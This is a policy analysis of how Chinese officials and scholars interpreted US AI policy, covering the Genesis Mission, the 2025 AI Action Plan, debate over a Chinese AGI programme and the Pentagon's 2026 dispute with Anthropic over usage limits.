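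The Fudan University centre that later wrote about Anthropic's call for a pause took the order most seriously. In *National Mobilization for the AI Era*, published in January, Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026) called it a nationwide mobilisation comparable to Apollo and the Manhattan Project in the intensity of the policy and the scale of the organisation. They saw both urgency and strategic ambition in it. Xin Yanyan is the centre's deputy secretary-general and Yao Xu is its secretary-general. Their co-authors, Zhang Ao, Wang Yibo and Yuan Luming, are research assistants there.

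They were right about the number of agencies and laboratories involved, but an order without a budget is weak evidence of mobilisation. It may have reminded them of Beijing's own approach to technology, the "new national system" (新型举国体制), which directs state institutes, laboratories and companies towards a common goal. Under that system, resources usually do follow an announcement from the top.

In *America's Genesis Mission*, published on the website China-US Focus, Li Yan (2025), by contrast, called the comparison with the Manhattan Project "little more than a political rallying point". Li directs the science, technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank under the Ministry of State Security, so this is the reading closest to the Chinese government. Li argued that the Manhattan Project succeeded because it concentrated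 resources on a single weapon in wartime secrecy. AI, in Li's view, depends on constant improvements in data, algorithms and computing power by many groups, and no country can monopolise it.

Yet Li took the mission itself seriously, calling it a major effort to solidify American dominance in AI. Li considered it clearly aimed at China, even though Trump named no country. The dominance Li described was a leading position in technology, not the power to disarm China. Li also wrote that the order acknowledged American science was lagging behind China's, but the order contains no such admission.

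Li named three obstacles: unstable policy, the demand for electricity, and the difficulty of getting agencies, laboratories and companies to share what they have. Policy has proved unstable, since Congress has withheld much of the money. Cooperation has gone better than Li expected, at least as measured by membership in the mission's consortium, which grew from about 40 in July 2026 to around 70 in November.

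Zhang Zhipeng (2025) saw American weakness instead in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, an opinion essay for the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper. Zhang argued that the US government had owned the engine of innovation in the 1940s, when it hired the scientists, set the agenda and controlled the patents. Now it was a "mere tenant" of its technology companies, buying services it did not own or understand. Zhang also called the mission an unfunded mandate and noted that "subject to available appropriations" appears six times in the order.

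The count is correct, and a year of budget disputes has borne out the point about money. But Zhang's evidence of dependence relies partly on misreadings. Zhang wrote that the energy secretary must "secure access" to proprietary data, using "secure" to mean "obtain". The order uses it as an adjective, requiring the platform to offer secure access to several kinds of data, including the government's own. Zhang also quoted an instruction to identify "resources available through industry partners" but left out the federal supercomputers that the same sentence lists first.

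All three readings treat the order as an act of the US government, unlike most Chinese commentary on Amodei. The Fudan researchers took it as evidence of present intent and growing capability. Li accepted the intent but doubted the capability, and Zhang thought the order exposed a loss of capability. Li's essay shows that a Chinese expert can dismiss an American slogan and still see the policy behind it as a challenge.

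Translation may have made US policy look more focused on AGI than it was. Another article on China-US Focus describes Trump's 2019 order on AI as part of a strategy for leadership "in the AGI domain", although AGI was not then a goal of US policy. Most likely, the author wrote 通用人工智能 in the broad sense of general-purpose AI and the translator chose the narrower English term.

### Two commissions as guides to later policy

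In 2024 the USCC recommended that Congress fund a race to AGI. Two years later, Congress had not done so. An analyst in Beijing who had expected the funding would still have been right about the rhetoric, and right to pay attention to the people involved, because Helberg became an under secretary of state. But some of the officials who shaped Trump's AI policy rejected the premise that AGI was imminent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called that idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", Transformer reports.

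An earlier body, the National Security Commission on AI, was a better guide. Congress created it and Eric Schmidt chaired it. In 2021 the commission reported that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It called for more federal money for research, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI.

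In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and the equipment to make them. *WIRED* traced the key work on these controls to a small group of officials that included Jason Matheny, who had worked at Schmidt's commission. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, a slower increase in spending than the commission wanted.

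There is little evidence of how Chinese readers received the 2021 report. They soon had the controls to discuss, which were a government action rather than a commission's advice.

Neither commission had any power to make policy, but one was the better guide, partly because of personnel and probably also because of the kind of proposal involved. Officials could tighten export controls under existing law, whereas an AGI project needed Congress to vote for a very large sum. A foreign analyst could have used that difference in November 2024 to judge which parts of the commission's advice were likely to be adopted.

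Companies had helped make the argument for a race familiar in Washington. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyses Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked lightly regulated AI to American values and rivalry with China, and that several senators then took up the theme. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found that companies' submissions to the Trump administration had thoroughly adopted the language of national security. Companies selling to the military also had a direct financial interest in this argument. Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI received one worth $249 million.

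None of this proves that lobbying caused the policies. American alarm about Chinese AI grew sharply after the State Council's 2017 plan. Transformer also accepts that some advocates of the race sincerely believe in it. It discloses that its own main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also supported research centres that shaped Biden's policy.

American companies and presidents have also used the race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that America stays ahead, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Biden restricted chip sales and Trump loosened the restrictions, and both administrations cited the race as their reason. A Chinese analyst who hears an American executive call for victory can therefore predict the tone of US policy fairly well, but not which policies the government will choose.

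### Whether Beijing started its own AGI programme

Chinese leaders might have started a Manhattan Project for AGI if they had believed that Washington was about to start one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke found no sign of such a project in China. In The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), they argued that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and that its leaders had not made it a national target. Beijing wanted AI to spread through the economy and raise productivity. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought the actual race to AGI was between American companies.

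Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, reached the same conclusion. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, he said that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI. The small scale of one AGI funding round by China's industry ministry supports his view. The round was for data centres with only 1,024 AI chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* The ministry also grouped AGI with humanoid robots and the metaverse.

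Matthew Johnson (2025), a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, disagrees in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. He argues that Beijing is pursuing frontier research and wide use of AI together, so evidence of one does not count against the other. He points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with backing from the city and two national ministries, and to local AGI programmes in Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) give him some support in *Wuhan's AI Development*, which found top state-funded institutes exploring routes to AGI other than large language models.

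Much of the dispute comes down to what 通用人工智能 means in particular documents.

| Document | Johnson's reading | The other reading |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | Already made generalisable intelligence a research goal | The term could still mean general-purpose AI |
| Beijing city measures, 2023 | Treated AGI as an achievable policy aim | Ordinary support for computing, data and models |
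| "AI+" plan, August 2025 | Made "applied AGI" a national benchmark | Does not mention AGI or superintelligence |

The other readings come from Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Chan and Transformer. Chan makes the point about the Beijing measures in *Does China care about AGI?*, a post in his newsletter High Capacity, and Transformer makes the point about the "AI+" plan. Johnson's case is weakest where he takes other terms to mean AGI. He acknowledges, for example, that Xi Jinping did not use the term in 2018, and the industry ministry's meeting in June 2025 discussed "general large models" (通用大模型), which are not necessarily AGI.

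Zilan Qian also gives evidence that Beijing has some interest in AGI. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China promises to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" and mentions general large models separately, so "AGI" can no longer mean only general-purpose AI. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI will change everything.

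In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes a similar position. He finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one. This fits the evidence better than either of the stronger claims, because the Chinese state funds AGI research but there is no public sign of a crash programme to reach AGI first.

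Even the evidence that China is pursuing AGI does not suggest that it is responding to the United States. Most of what Johnson cites began between 2017 and 2023, before Aschenbrenner's essay or the commission's recommendation. The five-year plan came out four months after the Genesis order, which makes it a more plausible response, but Qian traces its wording to Chinese scientists. In 2024, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory talked about fusing general and specialist models, and in 2025, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University linked swarms of AI agents to AGI.

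China's closest visible match to the Genesis Mission is an AI system for research that runs on its national supercomputing network. It went into service on 23 December 2025, a month after Trump's order, and The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026) presented it as a challenge to the American programme. A month is too short to build such a system, so the order could at most have affected the launch date or the publicity. The network itself dates from 2023, and China's science ministry launched a national programme of AI for research in March that year, according to IGCC's *Inside China's AI for Science Strategy*. The Star's article also describes Genesis as Washington's answer to China's "AI+" plan.

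### Why a missing programme proves little

Chinese leaders could have taken the American statements as evidence that Washington wanted AGI and still had reasons not to copy it. American export controls limit the number of advanced chips China can buy, so a race based on computing power would favour the United States. Many leading Chinese scientists also think AGI will need robots that learn from the physical world, which would take longer and make better use of China's factories.

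China might instead prefer to wait for an American breakthrough and copy it. The physicist Steve Hsu, after meeting investors, officials and researchers in China, described a "quiet confidence" there that the country could catch up within a few years of one. His account is second-hand, since Obsolete reproduces it from a reader's comment, but the strategy is plausible. A government that followed it might take American statements very seriously and spend its money on chips, factories and intelligence gathering.

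A programme might also exist without being labelled as one. Qian notes that the Chinese company MiniMax reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code, and that a state-backed institute in Shanghai had built a system that found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither used "recursive self-improvement", the American labs' term for AI that improves itself, or its Chinese equivalent, and the institute called its system a "self-evolving closed loop". The state could also keep a military project secret, as the US did with the original Manhattan Project.

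The lack of a Chinese AGI programme is only weak evidence that Beijing dismissed the commission's call, as some invented numbers show. An observer starts with a 50% chance that Beijing took the call seriously. If it did, the observer sees a 70% chance of there being no programme, for the reasons above. If it didn't, that chance is 85%. Seeing no programme then lowers the chance that Beijing took the call seriously from 50% to about 45% (0.35 out of 0.775).

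*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the American story of a race takes hold. Stokes's report gives Chinese readers new reason to believe that story. He recommends that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. CNAS is a private think tank, so this too is only advice.

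## The 2025 AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, four months before Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the White House published its general policy on AI, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". Three senior officials signed it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The plan was about as official an account of what Washington wanted from AI as a foreign analyst could get. The Chinese officials and scholars who discussed it in public said little about its military side and were more interested in its plan to have the rest of the world run on American AI.

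### Recommendations and orders

The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. It predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". A quotation from Trump above the introduction calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The government's web page, *AI Action Plan*, repeats the opening almost word for word but replaces "military" with "security" in the phrase about benefits. The change may mean nothing, but an analyst trained to compare official wording would notice it.

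Neither version describes military dominance in the strict sense. The section on the armed forces, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a database copy of the text, comes closest. It calls for the military to "aggressively adopt AI" so that the United States can maintain its "global military preeminence". The measures that follow are modest:

- work out which AI skills the Defense Department's staff need, and train them;
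- set up a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems;
- list routine work that AI could take over;
- agree with cloud companies on priority access to computing power in a national emergency;
- turn the senior military colleges into centres of AI research and teaching.

Other sections propose high-security data centres for the military and the intelligence services, more intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, and regular comparisons of how far American and rival security agencies have adopted AI. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* counts 19 of the more than 90 recommendations as involving the Defense Department.

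The plan is more ambitious about trade. It proposes exporting the "full AI technology stack", meaning hardware, models, software, applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. One purpose is to keep America's allies from becoming dependent on rivals' technology. The plan would also deny adversaries advanced chips, partly because these enable "novel military capabilities". Washington would look into using location features to check where chips are, extend export controls to more parts of chipmaking machines, and use tariffs if necessary to get allies to follow its controls.

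The plan describes its contents as "policy recommendations", so publishing it did not oblige any agency to act. On the same day, Trump signed three executive orders that did require agencies to act. *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* (Mok, 2025) lists their subjects as AI exports, permits for data centres, and "woke AI" in the federal government. None of the orders was about the armed forces, and the Pentagon set out its own AI strategy separately in 2026.

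The export order directed the Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House science office to create an export programme, and in March 2026 Commerce invited groups of companies to propose complete packages. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* points out that the administration also let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, although the plan called for tighter controls. An analyst who ignored the plan's introduction and read only the orders would have correctly predicted an export drive.

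### A stock phrase from the foreign ministry

The day after the plan came out, the news agency AFP asked the Chinese foreign ministry about America's attempt to cement its dominance. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that all parties should promote "the open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all". He added that countries should share the benefits of AI and not emphasise confrontation and competition. In the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2025* (2025), he does not mention dominance or armed forces.

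The reply is weak evidence of how the ministry judged the plan, because Guo ended an answer about China's own AI conference with the same phrase five days later, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025*. He was much sharper in April 2026, when a reporter asked about American accusations over the intellectual property of AI laboratories. He called the claims "utterly groundless" and urged Washington to stop "technological coercion", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). On these two occasions, at least, he responded more strongly to a specific accusation against China than to a general ambition to dominate AI.

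### Supplying the world's AI

Cai Cuihong, deputy director of Fudan University's AI governance centre, gave a much fuller reading in the August 2026 interview with Guancha.cn. Cai describes the plan as the latest stage in a policy that developed over three administrations. In his first term, Trump targeted particular companies and transactions, and his officials mainly asked who might obtain a given technology. Biden's officials focused on what limits a country's AI capability and imposed controls along the whole chain, from chipmaking to software tools and, in 2024, high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. In Trump's second term, Cai argues, Washington is competing for control of the global AI ecosystem. Cai cites the plan's call to export the full American AI stack as evidence.

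Cai doesn't think the restrictions have gone away. In Cai's account, all three administrations regarded China as America's most important competitor in AI and advanced chips as a matter of national security. Hine and Floridi (2025), in *Winning the AI Race?*, also conclude that the plan largely continues an older leadership strategy, with culture-war issues added. A Chinese analyst who had followed US policy since 2019 would therefore have learned little from the phrase "global dominance", though the export programme was newer.

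Cai and Wang (2026), in *从技术到权力* (roughly, "From Technology to Power"), explain why exports might worry Beijing. A country that builds its data centres with American chips and runs American models can't easily switch. It then has to accept American standards too, and becomes politically dependent on the United States. Cai and Wang call this a shift from technological leadership to ecosystem control. They argue that earlier presidents treated AI as a tool, whereas Trump treats leadership in AI as part of national power and of his own power.

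The plan's text supports much of this, since it offers the stack to members of an alliance and expects allies to adopt American export controls. The claim about Trump's personal power is based more on how he governs than on anything in the plan. Dependence is also a forecast, and customers can run Chinese open models without paying an American company. Hine and Floridi note that the United States and China still rely on each other's supply chains for chips and rare earths.

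Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, paid more attention to who was behind the policy. In *Behind America's New AI Policy*, Xiao (2025) gives Sacks a central role in drafting the plan and says it reflects the ideas of the "tech right", conservative entrepreneurs and investors who want less regulation. Xiao also names Peter Thiel, a founder of the defence software company Palantir, as a key advocate of military AI and technology exports. If Xiao is right, some executives' opinions are a fair guide to future state policy, because those executives or their friends now hold office. Xiao overstates Kratsios's role at Scale AI, calling him chief executive when he had been a managing director. But companies did help to shape the plan. Cai and Wang note that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were among those who sent 10,068 comments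 to the public consultation.

By 2026 Xiao was more worried about the language used in American policy discussions. In a chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the English edition of the Tsinghua report, Xiao complains that talk of "winning the AI race" dominates many of these discussions. Xiao argues that if governments treat every advance as one side's gain and the other's loss, they will find it politically difficult to cooperate on safety and may mistake a technical failure for an attack. So the rhetoric can do harm even if it doesn't reveal any plan for military superiority.

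Di Dongsheng is a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often exchanges views with Chinese officials. In September 2025, he wrote in *China's AI Strategy* that American AI development resembled the Daoist search for immortality. He wrote that Americans hope large models will reach a "singularity", after which AI would improve itself ever faster, and that they count on getting there before China. He describes what might follow as a "dimension reduction strike", an expression popular among readers of Liu Cixin's science fiction for an advanced civilisation crushing a less advanced one.

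That is close to military dominance, but Di doesn't expect it to happen. He thinks the singularity may never arrive and that the dream mostly comforts American technology companies as Chinese competitors overtake them. He also expects the investment boom to end in a crash. He advises Beijing to win markets in other countries with subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure, even at a loss.

The Action Plan does not mention a singularity, superintelligence or AGI. Di opens his essay with the plan, then describes beliefs that are much more common in Silicon Valley. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University places the plan, in the Tsinghua report, in a series of American documents since 2016 that Lu thinks lay the groundwork for AGI. Lu also counts it among four executive orders, though it was not an executive order. Both scholars attribute to the US government a goal that appears in frontier labs' announcements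 but not in the plan.

### Why the military part drew little comment

These scholars most often mention the threat of market control, and Cai adds the denial of technology. None of them treats the plan as a bid for military dominance. Xiao devotes two paragraphs of a 2025 essay to the Defense Department measures and reports the aim of military superiority without objecting to it.

Published PLA commentary on the plan is hard to find. RAND (2026) described AI as central to the PLA's aim of matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century, but its survey of PLA publications and statements ended in about mid-2025, around when the plan appeared. The closest Chinese study of American military aims, Liu and Li's (2024) *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* (roughly, "The Turn to AI in US Military Strategy and Its Effects"), predates the plan and was written by civilians. Liu and Li used American strategy documents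 and the Pentagon's organisation and spending to conclude that Washington wanted AI to help it win a contest between great powers. They warned that AI would weaken nuclear deterrence and advised China to prepare.

Censorship probably doesn't explain the scholars' silence, because they discuss American military AI freely elsewhere. Qi Haotian of Peking University warns in the Tsinghua report that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, and that the weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons or lose them. Qi does not mention the Action Plan. Cai and Wang discuss the plan, but they take their military evidence from other sources. They cite a ten-year, $20 billion US Army contract with the weapons company Anduril, Pentagon agreements with seven technology companies in May 2026, and the use of AI in operations in Venezuela and the Middle East.

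Those are better sources because a $20 billion contract is a costly signal, unlike a recommendation to teach AI at military colleges. The plan's wording also draws attention away from war by naming China in passages on censorship in Chinese models, the country's fast-growing electricity grid and its influence over international standards, but not in the section on the armed forces. Anyone who had followed the Third Offset Strategy already knew that the US wanted to stay ahead militarily.

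The ministry may have responded mildly because Chinese and American officials were about to hold trade talks in Sweden. Diplomacy may also have influenced Xiao, whose 2025 essay appeared on China-US Focus, an English-language site. Military researchers may have assessed the plan in the restricted internal system, so the lack of published articles is poor evidence of what the PLA thinks. The civilian scholars, at least, seem to have thought that contracts and operations were better guides to American military aims.

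### Ten American positions and one consensus

In the Guancha.cn interview, Cai describes disagreements within the United States between the parties, among government departments, between government and Silicon Valley, and among companies.

| American actor | Main concern, according to Cai |
|---|---|
| Republicans | Early regulation could make America lose to China |
| Democrats | Without regulation, social disorder will undermine innovation |
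| Defense Department and intelligence agencies | Worst cases, and whether a technology would help modernise China's military |
| Treasury | Whether American capital helps China develop sensitive technology |
| Commerce Department | Security, but also the markets American firms lose if controls go too far |
| State Department | Whether the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea will follow |
| Nvidia | Lost sales, and lost influence over standards |
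| Anthropic | Keeping America's lead, even at the expense of short-term revenue |
| Meta | Spreading open models; it doubts that banning Chinese ones would help |
| Start-ups and their investors | Rules that only large companies can afford to follow |

Cai warns against sorting these actors into hawks and doves, because the Defense Department is not always hawkish and the Treasury is not always moderate. Cai also discounts some American talk about China as local politics. In Utah, opponents of a data centre were accused of links to China, but there turned out to be no evidence. Cai thought the talk of national security obscured a conflict over local interests.

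But Cai finds "a very stable consensus" beneath the disagreements. All these actors regard China as the main state competitor in AI, so they argue about how to compete, where to stop and how much to sacrifice. If Cai is right, an analyst will learn more from finding out which department or company is winning the argument over a particular measure, such as chip exports, than from another American call to beat China. Agreeing to compete also doesn't mean agreeing to seek military dominance. A Commerce official protecting Nvidia's sales may want something quite different from a Pentagon official worried about the PLA.

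Cai and Wang's article describes a more unified country, where Trump and a small circle make most AI policy, loyalty matters more than expertise, and companies help carry out the state's strategy. The interview is the better guide to chip policy, where Nvidia and Anthropic have pushed the government in opposite directions.

### Whether China's plan was a reply

On 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan, the World AI Conference in Shanghai published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The plan proposed 13 actions, including work on shared infrastructure, safety and open-source AI. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. Semafor's *China unveils its own AI action plan* (2025) noted that the Chinese plan came "just days after" the American one, and readers could easily take it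 as a reply. Mok thought the timing might be a coincidence.

The dates support Mok's account. China Daily's *World AI Conference 2025 to be held on 70,000 sq m* (2025) gave the conference dates on 26 June. By 10 July the programme included a high-level meeting on AI governance, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025), and the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs attended the briefing. At the same briefing, the industry ministry said it would release a separate initiative on open-source AI at the conference, AI在线's *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology will release* (2025) reported. The timing of the American plan followed from Trump's order of 23 January, which allowed 180 days to produce it, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. That period ended on 22 July.

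Ten official bodies hosted the conference, and they are unlikely to have drafted and agreed on 13 actions in three days. Mok wrote that China had published its plan only in Chinese, but the foreign ministry's English text is timestamped 23:55 on the same day, which also suggests preparation. However, none of the earlier announcements mentions the governance plan, and Chinese officials had known since January that an American plan was coming. They could have adjusted the wording or the publicity at the last minute.

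China's plan does respond to American policy in a broader sense. Huanqiu's Chinese text calls for reducing and removing technical barriers, which is consistent with a response to the chip controls Washington had imposed since 2022. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* argues that Beijing developed its image as a champion of cooperation in direct opposition to those controls and to American talk of dominance. It also finds that both governments promote open models and want other countries to adopt their AI. Liang Zheng, a Tsinghua professor, was more conciliatory in the *Global Times* on the day of the release, suggesting that American strength in advanced models and China's many uses for AI would work best together.

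Beijing has since given the governance campaign more weight. Xi Jinping delivered the keynote at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). His premier had opened the conference the year before. In May 2026, Xi and Trump had agreed to start official talks on AI.

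One other Chinese action looks like a response to a specific American proposal. The Action Plan suggested using location features on advanced chips to make sure they were not in "countries of concern". In 2025 Chinese authorities alleged that Nvidia's H20 had "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" features, and they discouraged companies from using it. They may have had the plan in mind, but they also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and the allegation served that purpose either way.

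## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Less than six months after the Action Plan, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued its own AI strategy. The strategy used the term military "dominance" where the plan had used "preeminence", and it directed officials to buy AI models without limits on lawful military use. Anthropic refused to drop two of its limits, and in early March 2026 the Pentagon formally declared the company a risk to national security. The two Chinese ministries that commented that month responded to reports of what the Pentagon wanted from AI companies, and neither mentioned the strategy. Chinese commentators were interested in whether an American company can refuse its government at all.

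### Dominance as an instruction

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (U.S. Department of War, 2026) in a memo to senior officials and commanders on 9 January 2026. The memo's first heading is "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", and the phrase "Military AI Dominance" appears four more times. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He also told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model does not do what people intend.

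Hegseth did not define dominance. He wanted the armed forces to extend their lead in adopting AI, but he did not describe leaving a rival unable to defend itself. The memo doesn't name China either, though foreign readers can't see its classified annexes. Some of its seven priority projects could still worry a Chinese planner. Agent Network would use AI agents to help run battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). Project Grant would change deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure", but the memo doesn't explain what the pressure would be.

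Hegseth gave orders with deadlines, whereas the Action Plan had made recommendations. Each project needed one leader and a first demonstration within six months, and the newest commercial models had to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. Under the memo, the Pentagon will also use the Genesis Mission's computing platform, so a Chinese analyst who had classified Genesis as civilian science had reason to reconsider.

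The memo gives no total budget. The administration later sent a much costlier signal by asking Congress to raise the budget of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion for 2027. Zhang Aoran cites the request in *Drawing the Line* (2026), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Although only a request, it is better evidence of what Washington wants than five uses of a phrase.

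By then the Pentagon was already arguing with Anthropic over the company's limits on how its models could be used, and a paragraph near the end of the memo extended the Pentagon's demand to every AI supplier. Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

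### Two limits

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were already looser for the military than for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

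In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on killing without supervision and on surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
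| 26 February | Amodei replies that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree |
| 27 February | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth calls the company a supply-chain risk and bars military contractors from doing business with it |
| 2 March | China's foreign ministry comments on Pentagon talks with AI companies |
| 3–4 March | Hegseth makes the designation formal and notifies Anthropic |
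| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington |
| 11 March | China's defence ministry comments on the Pentagon's demand |
| 1 May | The Pentagon announces agreements with other companies for its classified networks |
| 27 August | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington rules for the Pentagon |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

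At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, under powers that Congress wrote to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security and forced it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, and he carried out the first. A foreign analyst could learn more from the second, because Hegseth was claiming the power to take a private company's technology on the government's terms.

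The government did not act as if Anthropic were dangerous. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei sent him contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". In July the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, but within a month said they could ignore the instruction for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, was still using Anthropic's products.

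### Where the court cases stand

Hegseth had designated the company under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Lin struck down one designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

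The appeals court upheld the other designation two to one. The majority thought Hegseth was reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, and it rejected the claim of retaliation, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the hearing in May, Karen LeCraft Henderson, the dissenting judge, had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

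Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of military contracts under the second law.

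Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits, but the cases concern what he did instead. Neither ruling settled whether the government could carry out that threat.

### What the two ministries said

China's foreign ministry spoke first. On Monday 2 March, a date that Xinhua's *Foreign Ministry* (2026) confirms, Shenzhen TV asked the spokesperson Mao Ning about reports that the Pentagon was discussing partnerships with leading AI companies, whose tools would search China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks for flaws to exploit in a conflict. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), Mao replied that the United States had been planting itself in Chinese infrastructure since before AI, and that Washington asks big technology companies to "directly serve US geopolitical,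 political and military targets". She said China had conveyed its deep concern "through multiple channels" and would protect its networks "with all measures necessary".

Mao was accusing the government, and she presented the companies as its instruments without mentioning their opinions. The reports she was asked about named no companies, so they don't prove that Anthropic was involved. But Anthropic's two limits would not obviously have ruled out such work. Its military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and protected only Americans from mass surveillance, so the gap between Anthropic and the Pentagon was narrower from Beijing's perspective than from Washington's.

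On 11 March a reporter asked China's defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, about the Pentagon's reported demand for unrestricted use of companies' AI, and about the American military's use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang warned that unrestricted military use of AI could make the catastrophe in the film *The Terminator* come true. He said China opposed using a lead in AI and other new technologies to seek 绝对军事霸权, literally "absolute military hegemony", which the ministry translated as "absolute military dominance" in its published English version.

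Jiang's phrase is the closest any Chinese official quoted here came to accusing Washington of seeking military dominance through AI, but he put it as a general principle and did not say outright that the United States was doing this. The ministry's headline and that of Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) were both about keeping humans in charge.

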